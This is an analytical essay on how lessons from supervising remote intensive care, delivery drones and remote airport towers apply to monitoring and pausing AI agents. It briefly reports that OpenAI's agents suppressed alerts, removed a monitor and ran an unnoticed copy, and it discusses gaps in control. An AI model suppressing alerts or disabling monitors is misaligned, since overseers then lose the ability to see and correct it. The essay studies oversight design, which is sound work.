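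Lilly's remote team monitored alerts and could order treatment itself if the bedside staff responded slowly to an unstable patient, whereas TELESCOPE's remote doctors only gave advice. They made 151,723 recommendations, about five per visit, and the local teams accepted 74%. They visited on only 68% of the eligible days and held no rounds at night or at weekends. TELESCOPE therefore tested scheduled expert review more than real-time supervision, and its result provides little evidence about a hub that can intervene at night.

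The idea that remote teams need authority is plausible but untested, because none of the 26 studies that Pscheidl and colleagues reviewed compared one remote model directly with another. A review by Kalvelage and colleagues (2021) concluded that remote teams do need authority, but Pscheidl and colleagues point out that it combined results adjusted for the severity of illness with unadjusted ones. *Telemedicine Intervention Improves ICU Outcomes* reports similar results whether remote doctors had limited or full powers to write orders.

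The hospitals also started from different positions. Lilly's hospital already had specialist doctors and one nurse for every one or two patients, and it had standardised its preventive care a year earlier, according to *Telemedicine with clinical decision support for critical care*. TELESCOPE excluded units that already had daily specialist rounds, regular performance reviews and full protocols. The two results suggest that remote experts help more where local expertise is already strong, which is the opposite of what one would expect. Perhaps advice is useful only where the bedside team has the staff, drugs and equipment to follow it. Remote doctors also can't free up beds on other wards, which recovered patients need before they can leave intensive care.

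The pandemic complicates the comparison further, because nearly three-quarters of TELESCOPE's patients arrived after it began. Pscheidl and colleagues have very low certainty about the effect on deaths across all 26 studies, which cover about 2.2 million patients. A follow-up trial in 25 Brazilian ICUs adds remote nurses, physiotherapists and pharmacists to the rounds and gives the local team an urgent line to the remote doctors. Pereira, Barbeiro and colleagues published the trial's protocol, *Evaluation of the clinical impact of different telemedicine practices*, in June 2026, without results.

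An AI company that sets up a central safety team faces the same two questions: whether the team can stop an agent or only advise the engineers who run it, and whether those engineers have time to follow the advice.

### Delivery drones

Under Part 107, the ordinary American rule for small commercial drones, a pilot may fly only one drone at a time and must keep it in sight. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can waive both limits. Companies that stage drone light shows use such waivers to fly hundreds of drones with one pilot. One pilot can do this because the drones follow a pre-programmed pattern over a closed area, with no traffic and no deliveries.

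Delivery companies fly drones beyond the pilot's sight and generally need an air carrier certificate under Part 135, the rule for charter airlines. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report Update 2026* (2026) counts seven drone operators with this certificate. The FAA sets the number of drones per pilot in each company's approval, so the United States has no general drone-to-pilot ratio for deliveries.

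A proposed rule, Part 108, would make drone flights beyond the pilot's sight routine. Individual pilots would no longer need an FAA certificate, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. Each company would instead train its own staff and appoint an operations supervisor, who is responsible for overall safety, and flight coordinators, who monitor the flights. Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* says a coordinator could watch several drones at once. The proposal would not set a single ratio of drones to coordinators, because the FAA would judge plans to fly multiple drones case by case, according to FLYING Magazine's *Breaking Down the BVLOS Drone Proposal*. The government was still reviewing the final rule on 3 December 2026, days before its legal deadline (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*).

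Case-by-case approval avoids the problems of a fixed ratio, but the company applying knows far more about its aircraft than the regulator does. Cummings and Mitchell's simulations of waiting time suggest a useful test, in which a company shows how long its drones wait for attention when several have problems at once.

The radio link between a drone and its operator sometimes fails. A car that loses its link can stop, but a drone in the air keeps using its battery, and many fixed-wing drones can't hover. Operators therefore program a lost-link procedure before take-off. The drone may circle and wait for the link to return, continue its route, fly back to base or land at a site chosen in advance.

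The right response to a lost link changes during the flight. Suppose a drone with a 20-minute battery loses its link after flying away from its base for eight minutes. It has 12 minutes of power left and needs eight to get back, so it can wait at most four minutes to reconnect.

A mobile network failure could cut off every drone in a city at once. If they all fly back to the same base, they arrive together, and the operator who would normally space them out can't reach them. The procedure for lost connections therefore has to work for the whole fleet as well as for one aircraft.

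### Remote airport towers

In a remote tower, air traffic controllers watch an airport on screens instead of through windows. Sweden opened the first in 2015, when controllers in Sundsvall took over air traffic control at Örnsköldsvik airport. At London City Airport, cameras on a 50-metre mast send live pictures to controllers in Hampshire. Software joins the pictures into a panorama and can label each aircraft with its flight number. Controllers use a movable zoom camera instead of binoculars.

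Most of the savings would come from letting one controller handle several quiet airports. Rainer Kaufhold argues in an interview with International Airport Review that controllers at such airports have spare capacity. A centre could also move an airport from one controller's desk to another's to balance the work.

But even quiet airports can get busy at the same time. Suppose two airports each have four flights an hour at random times, and each flight needs three minutes of close attention. A controller covering both would be busy only 40% of the time, yet about a third of the flights would overlap with one at the other airport. Timetables can reduce this overlap by spacing flights out, but an emergency can still coincide with another flight.

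IFATCA (2024), the international federation of controllers' associations, warns that controlling several airports at once depends heavily on whether controllers can keep track of each one. Meyer and Fricke (2016), in *Investigating the Safety-Relevance of Limited Distinctive Features*, say this places new demands on controllers' attention and memory. A controller who mixes up two similar-looking runways could rely on information about the wrong one when clearing a plane to land.

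International guidance recognises remote control of one airport at a time, according to IFATCA (2025), and air traffic companies are now considering simultaneous control of several. Guidance from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers the number and size of the airports, and aircraft movements that coincide. According to African Pilot (2025), two pilots' organisations, IFALPA and the European Cockpit Association, oppose simultaneous control because they consider the safety evidence thin. They treat sequential control, in which a controller handles different airports at different times, separately.

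The critics are right that much of the evidence comes from simulations and trials. Researchers can't settle the question soon from accident records, because accidents are rare. An airport with 20 flights a day has 73,000 in ten years. If none of them crashed, the true accident rate could still be as high as one in about 24,000 flights, which is far too high for an airline. Researchers therefore also need to count smaller errors, such as late instructions and aircraft that come too close together.

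If the cameras fail, controllers can hold departures and send arriving aircraft to another airport. That works well for one small airport, but if a centre that serves ten airports loses power, all ten need help at once and their usual controllers can't give it.

### The arrangements side by side

| | Remote intensive care | Delivery drones (US) | Remote towers | Robotaxis (US) | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
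| Time to act | Seconds in an emergency, hours for routine work | Seconds near an obstacle, minutes after a lost link | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to minutes | Seconds to days |
| Systems per person | 74–98 beds per remote nurse at Penn | One under Part 107, more with FAA approval | Usually one airport at a time | About 43 vehicles per Waymo agent on duty | No standard ratio |
| Safe fallback state | Bedside staff continue treatment | Wait, return or land | Aircraft wait or divert | Stop, ideally at the roadside | Pause without further model output |
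| Licensing | Professional licences for doctors and nurses | Pilot certificate now, none under the proposed rule | Controller's licence | Usually a driving licence, plus company tests | No licence for the job |
| Incident reporting | Often internal or voluntary | Mandatory for serious accidents | Mandatory in Europe, including many near misses | Mandatory for many crashes, but not for requests for help | Mandatory in California for some critical incidents |
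| Strength of evidence | Large trials with mixed results | Simulations and individual approvals | Simulations, trials and some live service | Company figures, crash reports and one paid check | Company accounts and one short independent test |

Of the three fields, remote intensive care has the best evidence, but even there nobody knows which arrangement works best. Staffing ratios can't be compared directly across the fields, because the 74 patients a remote nurse monitors all have bedside nurses too, while a controller responsible for one airport may have several aircraft in the air.

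### What carries over to AI agents

People in all these jobs have similar limitations. They wait for rare events (at Penn, about one matter in 86 was an emergency) and divide their attention between several patients, aircraft or airports. They also share responsibility with someone elsewhere who may ignore their advice, as local teams in Brazil did a quarter of the time. Findings about fatigue, missed signals and poor handovers concern the supervisor more than the machine, so they should also apply to people who supervise software agents.

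Aviation's method of learning from near misses should also work for AI supervision. Since 1976, American pilots and controllers have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them. The FAA generally doesn't use those reports to punish people. AI laboratories could set up a similar scheme with an independent body. An on-call responder who nearly dismissed a real alert could report the mistake without telling their employer, and other laboratories could learn from it.

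Anything that depends on how the supervised system behaves carries over less easily. Gaube and colleagues point out that AI systems are more independent, are opaque, interact with one another and are released soon after they are developed. These differences cause at least four problems for the analogy.

**Speed.** If an agent writes 40 words a second and a person reads four, it would take 1,000 people to read everything that 100 such agents write. A patient's heart can also stop in seconds, but a nurse can notice this without checking every heartbeat. Speed matters less when harm takes time to develop, as in the Hugging Face breach.

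Shared faults are harder to staff for than unrelated ones. If 100 systems each need help 1% of the time and their problems are unrelated, more than five will need help at once in only about one moment in 2,000. If they share a fault that appears 1% of the time, all 100 will need help together in one moment in 100. The average workload is the same, but a team that could manage the first case would be overwhelmed in the second. Waymo faced such a surge during the power cut, and copies of one AI model could cause surges more often.

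A controller can work at the same airport for years, and the human body works the same way from one year to the next. But an AI model may change within months, and its supervisors' experience may then mislead them. These changes also make slow research less useful. TELESCOPE's follow-up trial was due to run for two years, and a trial of AI supervision that long would probably outlast the model it studied. Laboratories need shorter tests that they can repeat with each release, using the same staff and the same alerts.

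OpenAI's agents have, for whatever reason, suppressed alerts and removed a monitor. Medicine and air traffic control offer little guidance on this kind of interference. A heart monitor can fail, but patients don't switch it off to avoid attention. Banks' defences against fraud by their own staff may be a better model, because they are designed for the possibility that the person under supervision will alter the records.

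### Pausing agents

A laboratory can answer some of these objections by pausing its software agents, which is impossible with an aircraft in flight or a patient with failing lungs. It can pause thousands of agents, save their work and resume it later, usually with some delay. If agents act too fast for people to follow, an automatic monitor can pause them, and people can then read what the agents did. If they all fail together, the laboratory can pause them all and investigate one copy, whereas a hospital has to treat every patient.

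This advantage depends on what the agents are doing. An agent sorting research papers can stay paused for a weekend, but pausing one that directs ambulances or balances an electricity grid would create an emergency unless a person or a simpler program could take over at once. As companies give agents more of this kind of work, pausing them will become more dangerous, like shutting down an aircraft's engine in flight.

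A pause also can't bring back anything that has already left the laboratory, such as an email, a payment or stolen passwords. It doesn't stop an agent that no monitor has flagged, or a copy that the laboratory doesn't know is running, such as the one that OpenAI overlooked in July.

Pausing every agent also becomes disruptive once many customers rely on them. A company might hesitate to stop 100,000 customers' work over one uncertain alert, even though each pause would cause little disruption on its own. It could first pause only the agents that share the suspect version or task, then pause more if the problem spread.

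Drone operators decide before take-off what the aircraft should do if it loses contact, depending on where it is in the flight. A laboratory could do the same for each stage of an agent's task. An agent halfway through changing a database might finish or reverse the current step before pausing, while an agent that has started copying passwords should stop immediately.
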